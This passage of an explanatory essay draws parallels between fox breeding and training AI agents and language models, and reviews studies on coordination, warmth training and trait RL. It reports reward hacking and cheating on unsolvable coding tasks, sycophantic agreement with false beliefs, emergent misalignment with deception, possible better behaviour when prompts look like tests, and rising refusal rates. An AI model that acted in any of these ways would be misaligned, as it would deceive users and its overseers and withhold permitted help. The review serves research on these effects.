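Researchers can also set agents' concern for others by hand, which makes its effects easier to isolate. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target division of rewards, expressed as an angle, where 0° means everything for the agent itself, 45° equal shares and 90° everything for the others. An agent lost reward in proportion to the gap between its target and the actual division.

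The researchers trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same reward.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
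|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned the highest total reward in Harvest, but it was distributed very unequally. Their equality score of 0.29 is what a population would get if 29 per cent of its agents split everything evenly and the rest got nothing. Most of the altruists had specialised in supporting others, and a few in collecting the rewards. An engineer who looked only at the total would have chosen this population and missed both the inequality and the narrow skills.

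McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations produce agents with more general skills. The median agent in the varied populations earned more, 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But this comparison mixes the effects of variety and of the average target. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the varied ones had averages from 15° to 75°. At 45°, the only average both kinds share, the difference in totals is small compared with the spread between repeated runs. The researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, so the varied populations' good results there may come from a less extreme target instead of from variety.

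Their closer analysis of two successful varied populations, one per game, is more convincing. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and they cleaned more. They also kept further away from other agents, which helps to avoid stripping a patch but was not directly rewarded. The researchers had assigned the targets at random, so the targets probably caused these differences. Nobody has reported this kind of test of association within a population for the foxes' white patches.

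### Cooperative agents among strangers

All the agents in these experiments played with members of their own population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 tests that pair agents with unfamiliar partners. An agent trains with its own group in one of 21 games, then plays the same game with the unfamiliar partners without further training. These partners are the minority in some tests and the majority in others.

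The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in two versions. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents learned from the group's average reward. The selfish version is a good control because it had the same algorithm, game and amount of training as the prosocial version.

Overall, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. The difference was especially clear in two games that require coordination, including Stag Hunt, where cooperating is rewarded only if the partner cooperates too. With two of the algorithms, prosocial agents did about as well as selfish ones in training but scored closer to random play when matched with strangers. They had never met a defector in training, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup the result was reversed, and only prosocial agents did significantly better than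 random.

Not every lower score indicates a fault, because the main score counts only what the tested agents earn for themselves. If a prosocial agent gives up 5 points so that its partners gain 20, its score falls by 5. When Leibo and colleagues measured the partners' earnings, they found partners earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. An engineer who wants cooperative agents would have to look at both groups' earnings to distinguish useful generosity from exploitation.

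Prosocial training also caused some agents to learn little in games that need close teamwork, probably because an agent that receives a share of everyone's reward is rewarded even when it does nothing. In Chicken, a game in which two defectors get the worst result, prosocial agents greatly increased their partners' rewards but made those rewards slightly less equal, perhaps because only some partners found a cooperator to exploit.

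Some agents that were not prosocial also had narrow skills. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one of the ordinary algorithms did well in other tests but badly when copies of a single agent filled every place, because some had learned roles that required others to do the rest. Each version of each algorithm was trained only once per game, so some of the differences in single games may be due to chance.

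High scores on such tests may also have little to do with cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed entries to a contest based on Melting Pot and found that the top entries tended to do well in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities. An engineer who kept only the contest's winners might therefore select mainly for skills other than cooperation.

### How private conventions arise

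Agents can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even when they all share the same goal. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain this with a two-player game. Each player picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They score only if they pick the same lever, with 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 point every time. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. If an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Two strangers who thought about the problem would both choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and earn 0.9 points.

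Selection on joint success removes the agents that could cooperate with strangers. A pair that uses the tenth lever scores 0.9 in training, so it loses to every pair that agrees on one of the other nine. Selection therefore favours pairs with a private convention, though chance determines which of the nine levers each pair settles on.

Population-based training could hide the problem, although this is again an inference. Once all the agents descend from one ancestor, they all pull the same lever, so any two of them will earn 1 point. The engineer has to test her agents with partners from a separate run to notice that the convention is private.

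Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called *other-play* that removes many such conventions. They tested it on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained in the ordinary way develop secret codes for these hints. In one case, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean that it should play the second card.

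In other-play, the program shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every game. A code such as "blue means discard" then stops working because one player's blue may be the other's red, but hints that describe the cards still work. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, and some methods also trained the agents to predict which cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
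|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with the training partner are almost identical, so selecting on them would not distinguish an agent that can play with strangers from one that can't. The researchers also trained agents in a population, but those agents did not play well with strangers.

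Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with an ordinary agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary one. The ordinary agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A high score with agents trained the same way therefore doesn't guarantee a high score with people.

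Other-play doesn't solve the problem completely. One agent still used a code in which a hint about *any* colour meant that its partner should play the fifth card, and shuffling the colours can't prevent this. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a more general gap. When several incompatible strategies are equally good under other-play, separately trained agents may settle on different ones. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this in their version of the problem. But, as they acknowledge, an arbitrary rule that everyone has to share in advance is itself a convention.

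### Language-model agents selected over generations

A language model can pass on a strategy as text, without changing its weights. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used this to select agents over ten generations. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, played a game in which a donor decides how much of its resources to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner again, but each donor could see how its partner had recently treated others.

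After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified strategies. The researchers ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

Selection favoured wealth rather than generosity, so giving could spread only if agents rewarded generous partners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed lasting cooperation in three of their five runs. Resources rose and then collapsed in some Gemini runs, and fell slightly in all five GPT-4o runs.

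The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the two failures began with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But even if the starting level made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs were the three with the highest initial donations.

The Price equation helps identify what may have driven the increase. In the best run of each model, average donations rose by 4.35 per cent per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65 per cent with GPT-4o. Part of the rise may come from selection, because in six generations of the Claude run the survivors had been more generous than the agents that were dropped. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous,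 and this difference belongs to the transmission term. Claude may simply have tended to make strategies more generous when rewriting them, and GPT-4o to make them less generous.

The study had no line in which the survivors were chosen at random. Such a line would show how much donations change through rewriting alone, and would cost about as much as the original runs, roughly 10 dollars each for Claude.

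The strategies also became more complicated. One Claude strategy in the first generation set a starting donation and then followed a simple average, with upper and lower limits. By the tenth generation, a typical strategy had separate weights for three earlier donations, a penalty formula and small random adjustments. It also called for larger donations in the final 14 per cent of rounds, but agents could never apply this rule because they did not know how many rounds there would be.

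Useless rules in successful strategies are more likely to come from rewriting than from hitchhiking. Strategies became more complicated with all three models, even GPT-4o, whose agents became less generous. The prompt told new agents to modify the advice they received, and language models may tend to do this by adding to it.

The surviving agents' behaviour depended heavily on what they could see. Claude agents cooperated less when donors saw only one earlier donation instead of up to three. When agents could also spend resources to punish partners, Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters and became richer on average, while Gemini agents did so in 14 per cent and became much poorer. Every agent in a run used the same model, so nobody knows whether the cooperative strategies would have survived if the agents had interacted with agents using a different model.

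### When users copy whatever pays

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied selection in larger populations with newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). They asked each model to write collective or selfish strategies for three games and to turn each strategy into a short program. This gave them 9,216 programs, which they could run in large groups with little computation.

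They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that used one of the models and one of the attitudes. After each set of games, a user compared payoffs with a random peer and sometimes adopted that peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 per cent when the two had earned the same, and it was higher the more the peer had out-earned the user. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

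The table shows the share of users with the collective attitude at the end, and the group's welfare as a percentage of the range between the worst and best possible results.

| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

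Random switching between attitudes was equally likely in both directions, so the collective share would average 50 per cent without selection. Against that baseline, selection disfavoured the collective attitude in every setting except small groups sharing a resource.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. Part of the difference also comes from the payoffs. In the public-good game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large in the larger group.

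Users copied model and attitude together, so the two were completely linked. In the disaster game with groups of 64, 87 per cent of users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini, nearly all of them with the selfish attitude. When groups of four shared a resource, 84 per cent ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the attitudes. Much of the collective attitude's success in that game may therefore be due to the model it came with.

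The label "collective" also covered quite different behaviour. Across all possible histories of a short public-good game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time and Gemini's 39 per cent. In the disaster game, the collective strategies cooperated too much, because once half the group has contributed, further contributions are wasted. Someone who selects assistants by their stated attitude could get too little cooperation in one game and too much in another.

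These simulations selected agents for payoff, not cooperativeness, so they are most useful as a warning about what could happen after an engineer releases cooperative agents and users start choosing among them. However, real users have reasons other than payoff for their choices, and the simulated assistants could not communicate or build reputations.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the Melting Pot approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of scenario, including haggling, organising workers and agreeing on a pub. Contestants wrote the code around a language model, such as the code that handled its memory and processed its observations. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers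 ranked the agents on new ones. The five best agents then played one another to decide the winner.

Some agents did moderately well in negotiation, but they struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Persuasion and enforcement help a cooperative group deal with free riders, so this weakness resembles the exploitability of the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. The result only suggests a side effect, because the underlying model may have been bad at persuasion from the start. Showing that selection for cooperation had weakened these abilities would require comparing the entries with agents built in the same way for a different goal.

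### Which studies can show a side effect

The experiments differ in what they can establish, mainly because of their comparison populations.

| Study | What selection or training favoured | Comparison population | Other traits measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Score on a task | Same number of agents, no copying | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Group's total reward | Agents without reward networks | Equality, fines, how long apples lasted |
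| McKee and colleagues | Targets set by hand | Agents with selfish targets | Equality, distance from others |
| Leibo and colleagues | Group's average reward | Same algorithms, own reward only | Results with strangers, partners' earnings and equality |
| Hu and colleagues | Joint score of a pair | Same method with other-play | Results with strangers and people |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Own resources | No unselected line | Examples of strategies |
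| Willis and colleagues | Own payoff | None simulated, but chance predicts 50 per cent | Model used, group welfare |

The evidence is strongest for dependence on familiar partners, where the Hanabi experiment had many separately trained agents and a very large effect. The evidence that prosocial agents are exploitable comes from work with a good control but few repeated runs. Inequality among altruists appeared in four populations per game, though only with the most extreme target. The evidence that donor-game strategies grow more complex is only suggestive.

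None of these studies selected agents on a direct measure of cooperativeness, kept an unselected line and also measured a broad set of other traits. An engineer could do all three with moderate resources. She would start several lines from the same saved population and copy the most cooperative agents in each, recording which agent each copy replaced. For each selected line, she would run a control line that follows the same record, but with the starting agents assigned to places at random. Both lines would have the same family tree and therefore the same loss of diversity, but cooperativeness would not influence which agents were copied in the control line.

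## Training language models for warmth or good conduct

When developers train a single language model, they select among its possible answers, making some more probable and others less. If the answers that gain probability are more courteous than those that lose it, the model becomes more courteous, even if no one rewarded courtesy.

### How far training one model resembles breeding

Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic question four times. Two right answers score 1 point each and two wrong answers score 0, so the average is 0.5. A common form of reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. If both right answers happened to open with a compliment and neither wrong answer did, compliments will tend to become more common too.

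Training a model differs from breeding because all of the model's answers come from the same weights. A breeder who keeps one fox doesn't change the foxes she never tested, but making one answer more probable can change a model's answers to prompts that never appeared in training. The Price equation still holds, because it counts every change in probability whatever its cause. For the same reason, it can't explain why an answer that nobody rewarded became more probable.

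Developers also use supervised fine-tuning. They write or collect example answers, rather than choosing among the model's own, and adjust the weights to make those examples more probable. The model might almost never have produced such answers itself, so this is more like bringing in outside animals than keeping the best of the herd. The example answers bring all their traits with them, as outside animals do.

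### Hints that paid

In the arithmetic experiment described in the first section, Soubki and colleagues trained small models, some of which learned to follow a user's wrong hints. The researchers also used these training runs to test how well the Price equation accounts for such a change.

To measure hint-following, they gave the model each test question with two different wrong hints, say B and D. They took the share of B answers when the hint was B and subtracted the share when the hint was D. The difference is 1 for a model that always copies the hint and 0 for a model that ignores hints, even if it tends to answer B.

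They also saved the model after each of 100 updates. For each update, they sampled 1,024 answers from the old model to each version of the questions and calculated how much the new model raised or lowered each answer's probability. The Price estimate was the sum, over the whole run, of the covariances between these changes and the answers' scores. Averaged over three runs, it came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

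This close agreement is expected, because the Price equation is an identity and the estimate uses the updated model. The agreement shows that about a thousand sampled answers per update are enough for an accurate estimate, but it doesn't show that hint-following spread without earning reward. The table gives the chance of a right answer for a model that can't do the sum and either follows the hint or picks one of the other three options.

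| Training hints right | Follows the hint | Avoids the hint | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Near zero |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Model follows almost every one |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Model follows almost every one |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Model follows almost every one |

Hint-following spread only where it was right more often than random guessing (25 per cent of the time). An experiment on hitchhiking would need a habit that is correlated with right answers but does not help produce them.

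### Features inside the model

In a second experiment in the same paper, Soubki and colleagues tracked a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into separate features, in this case 32,768. Before training, they had the model answer mathematics word problems and calculated how strongly each feature's activity correlated with a correct answer. They then chose fifteen features to follow: the five with the most positive correlation, the five with the most negative, and five with almost none.

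They measured the features at the thirteenth of the network's 24 layers and trained only the layers after it, so a given text always produced the same feature activity, and the average could change only if the model wrote different texts. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active. The five controls stayed near their starting levels overall. Across three runs, the Price estimates of the change at each update correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

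That correlation again follows from how the quantities are calculated. The more useful finding is that a correlation measured before training predicted the direction of the change, as a genetic correlation does in breeding. The prediction held only briefly, because the features levelled off after three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving.

The researchers did not work out what the features represent. Some may reflect careful calculation, in which case training selected for them directly. A general change in answer length could also have moved many features at once, because a feature's score was its highest value anywhere in the answer and longer answers had more chances to score high.

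### Habits that make no difference to the reward

A habit can also spread when it has no association with reward at all. The research group Geodesic showed this in a toy model with three possible answers. The model holds a number for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities, so that an answer with a higher number is more probable. Each training step changes the number for answer i in proportion to

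p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the answer's probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The first factor is there because a model has to give an answer before training can reinforce it.

Suppose a model gives a courteous right answer 30 per cent of the time, a plain right answer 20 per cent and a wrong answer 50 per cent. Right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The logit for the courteous answer rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the logit for the plain one by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. After this step, the probabilities are about 36, 23 and 41 per cent. The courteous answer has gained more than the plain one, both absolutely and proportionally, although both earn the same reward.

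This is another difference from breeding. If foxes with and without white feet have equally many pups, the ratio between them stays the same apart from drift. In the toy model, whichever of two equally good answers starts out more common keeps increasing its lead over the other as long as some answers are still wrong. The lead can grow slowly, though. In this example, courteous answers rise from 60 per cent of the right answers to about 83 per cent if training continues in very small steps until only 1 per cent of all answers are wrong.

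Chance also affects the outcome, because real training samples only a few answers at each step. Geodesic simulated runs that all began with two equally good answers at equal probability. With small samples and large steps, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, because an answer that happened to come up more often at first became more probable and so came up more often later. This resembles genetic drift in a population with few founders, except that training amplifies the early chance differences.

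In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have human-like feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. This is an extreme case of runs diverging because the model set its own rewards, so an early change in its answers could also change what it rewarded. Zhong also used two different wordings to ask for the rating, which may explain some of the variety, and he calls the work a toy project.

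In another of Geodesic's examples, the reward does differ between the answers. An honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve every case, while a cheat that always works earns 1. If the model rarely tries the cheat at the start of training, it learns the honest method first. As its honest performance approaches the limit, it can earn more only by cheating, and with enough further training cheating replaces the honest method. An engineer who stopped training early would wrongly conclude that it doesn't produce cheating.

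Geodesic applied the same reasoning to motives. Two ways of thinking that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so the one that is more common at the start increases its lead. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures looked identical throughout training but behaved differently in new situations. This resembles the fear-of-human test, in which a calm bird and one that is only quiet can both get a low score.

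These results follow from simple equations, and Geodesic warns that they don't prove language models behave the same way. The toy model has three answers and one task. In a real model, courteous and plain answers share most of their weights, so training on one may well strengthen the other.

### Why traits spread across tasks

Developers train models on many kinds of task at once, and this may affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to compare reasoning that aims at reward with habits that earn reward without aiming at it. It hypothesises that more varied training favours the reasoning that aims at reward. A habit such as checking the units in a physics problem helps only with similar problems, while working out what the grader rewards and supplying it can help on every task, so every task reinforces it.

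In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more varied training must be, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Making an unwanted strategy ten times rarer before training would therefore multiply the variety needed for it to take over by a roughly constant factor, but would not rule it out.

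Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for such questions called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

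This goes beyond the accounting of Soubki and colleagues. If a model becomes more flattering, an engineer can use the Price equation to show that flattering answers gained probability. To remove the cause, she also needs to know which tasks or graders raised their probability.

### Training models to be warm

The clearest experiment on selecting a language model for a friendly disposition used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to write more warmly. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, and so to see the model as friendly, sociable and trustworthy.

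The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with equal numbers of factual, technical, creative and other requests. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewritten replies with the originals. They then trained each model on the full set and used the version from after the second pass, because warmth rose steeply until then and levelled off afterwards.

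To check that the training had worked, the researchers had the models answer 1,500 new prompts. They scored the answers with a published measure of how closely the wording resembled speech between friends rather than strangers. Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

The researchers then tested accuracy with 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After allowing for differences between tasks and models, the average rise was 7.43 points.

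These percentage points are easy to confuse with relative increases. If a model's error rate goes from 10 to 16 per cent, it has risen by 6 percentage points, but the model makes 60 per cent more errors. The study's average relative increase was 60.3 per cent, so headlines reporting "60 per cent more errors" and "7 points" could describe the same result. The paper's abstract also reports a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range must describe particular models and kinds of prompt, because no task had an average rise of 10 points on plain questions.

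The effect depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers added a sentence to each question that expressed a feeling, a relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In other versions they added a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
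|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. According to the paper, warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm false beliefs, again in relative terms. Agreeing with users accounts for only part of the 11-point gap. In the same analysis, warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even when the message contained neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about 4 points seem specific to the false belief. The rest looks like the general loss of accuracy.

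Some of the extra agreement may be a direct result of the training rather than a side effect. The training was meant to increase validating language, along with empathy, informal wording and inclusive pronouns, and a model that learns to write "you're right to wonder about that" has learned something close to "you're right". GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections while rewriting the replies. Even if all 50 of the checked replies were faultless, up to about 6 per cent of the full set could have had such faults.

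### Cold models as an opposite line

Animal breeders learn more from two lines selected in opposite directions than from one. Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar comparison with three of their models. They also trained these on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral instead of warm. The original version of each model, without either kind of training, served as the control.

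The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79 per cent of the comparisons. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy, because the cold models were also fine-tuned. The comparison can't show which part of the warm style caused the loss, since the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

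Other explanations also accounted for little of the gap. Warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals, but controlling for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. These standard tests alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the warm models.

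The five models serve partly as replicate lines. If training had been equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, the chance of all five becoming less accurate would have been 1 in 32. However, they all learned from the same rewritten replies, so any peculiarity of that set would have affected all of them. Training on a second set, rewritten by a different model or by people, would show how much of the loss in accuracy depends on the first.

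The researchers also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without any training. Accuracy fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. When the user stated a false belief, the drop reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. The association between warmth and error therefore existed before anyone fine-tuned the models, perhaps because people who write warmly also avoid contradicting each other. An engineer can forecast side effects with little effort by asking a model to act out a disposition before training for it, and measuring what else changes.

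The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. People may rarely combine a sad confession with a factual question and a false belief, and companies may train for warmth with more elaborate methods. But companion services may train on conversations that are far more emotional than those in this study.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Warmth and accuracy are related, because people who want to be kind sometimes avoid the truth. *Emergent misalignment* is a more surprising side effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful advice and deceived users in conversations unrelated to code.

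In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. As intended, its score on a health test fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on general questions about its values and intentions, which had nothing to do with medicine, fell more, by 0.46.

The leading explanation resembles pleiotropy. Models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad advice may strengthen a malicious character instead of just one bad habit. Researchers have found internal features that correspond to such characters, and when they strengthened these features, models misbehaved across a wide range of tasks. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw several behaviours change together.

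### Training for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility (openness to correction, a form of docility). A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants to install a risky software update on hundreds of warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and these determined the reward.

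The researchers trained one model on a mixture of 95 per cent ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5 per cent of these conversations. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

They then compared the two models on 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating on programming tasks and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

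Some of these gains are not side effects. If training rewards truthfulness and the model then does better on a test of honesty, the test mostly measures the intended change again. A version trained only on health conversations gives better evidence of side effects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with one significant decline. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, it scored 0.40 for not cheating, against 0.14 for the baseline, although the health conversations taught it nothing about code. In the reverse test, a version trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

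To control for the choice of data, the researchers also trained a model on the same 5 per cent of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did no better than the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the conversations alone.

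### What the baseline leaves open

The baseline shows what the new data added compared with the same amount of ordinary training. Ordinary training can teach a model to cheat, so a higher final score than the baseline's could mean that the trait-trained model improved from its starting point, that the baseline became worse, or both.

The published error bars reflect variation among test questions, not among repeated training runs. The 53 evaluations therefore all measure the same two models, much as 45,000 foxes still made only one tame line. If the baseline run had turned out badly by chance, many evaluations would have favoured the other model. The helpfulness control makes this less likely, because it was a separate run and ended up close to the baseline. Several repeated runs of each kind would show whether the difference was due to chance variation between runs.

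The experiment with bad medical advice used a different baseline, a model that had received no reinforcement learning. After the same harmful fine-tuning, the trait-trained model's score on general questions about values fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for this baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection. Their test with harmful instructions is fairer because it used the matched baseline. When they told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell by 0.25 for that baseline and 0.12 for the trait-trained model.

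Trait training had one unwelcome side effect, which was more frequent refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. A model that refuses everything would pass many tests for harmful behaviour, just as a sluggish fox would pass a test for calmness. But when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain most of the gain.

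The gains were also smaller on realistic material. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and the average improvement on those was 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. Models may misbehave less in ordinary use, which leaves less to improve, or they may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. The researchers can't rule out the second explanation.

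Most of the evaluations measured conduct that the developers wanted to improve, so they are better suited to finding welcome side effects than unwelcome ones. Outside this list, the researchers found no loss of ability in science, mathematics or programming and no sign that the model had become harder to monitor. A broader search would also score traits with no obviously good direction, such as answer length, tone and willingness to take sides. The researchers trained all fifteen traits together, so the study can't show which trait produced which improvement.

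Before training, the researchers compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations to see whether models that behaved well on one also tended to behave well on others. The average correlation between evaluations was only about 0.11, though this was more than chance would produce. A developer relying on this figure would have expected much weaker side effects than the training produced. Released models differ in age, size and purpose, so correlations among them are a poor substitute for changing one behaviour in a single model and measuring the others.

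The result may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with publicly available models and their own training data. They reproduced the central findings with GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in fields left out of training and greater resistance to harmful instructions. The effects were much weaker with other models. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, or that newer models had less room to improve.

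## Reducing unwanted side effects

A breeder who expects an unwanted side effect can consider the affected trait when choosing parents, and an engineer can do much the same by changing what training rewards. Both usually give up some of the improvement they wanted, and they protect only the traits they measure.

### The restricted selection index

In the fox example, selecting for docility shifts the moult by 1.68 days per generation. Kempthorne and Nordskog showed in 1959 how to prevent such a shift with a *restricted selection index*, a weighted sum of traits whose weights keep the expected change in one trait at zero.

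Suppose the breeder ranks her foxes on

I = docility + b × moult date

with moult date in days. The average moult date should stay where it is if the index has no covariance with the inherited part of moult date. That covariance is 1.2 + 36b, where 1.2 is the inherited covariance between the two traits (0.4 × 0.5 × 6) and 36 is the inherited variance of moult date. Setting it to zero gives b = −1.2/36, or about −0.033. A fox that moults ten days late therefore loses a third of a point.

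The expected gain in docility is the selection intensity times the covariance between the index and inherited docility, divided by the standard deviation of the index. The covariance is 0.25 − 0.033 × 1.2 = 0.21. If the measured traits have a 0.2 correlation, the standard deviation of the index is 0.99. Docility then improves by 1.4 × 0.21/0.99 = 0.30 per generation instead of 0.35, which is 15 per cent less.

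The loss depends heavily on the genetic correlation. The table changes only that number and keeps the measured correlation at 0.2.

| Genetic correlation | Gain in docility per generation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 38% |
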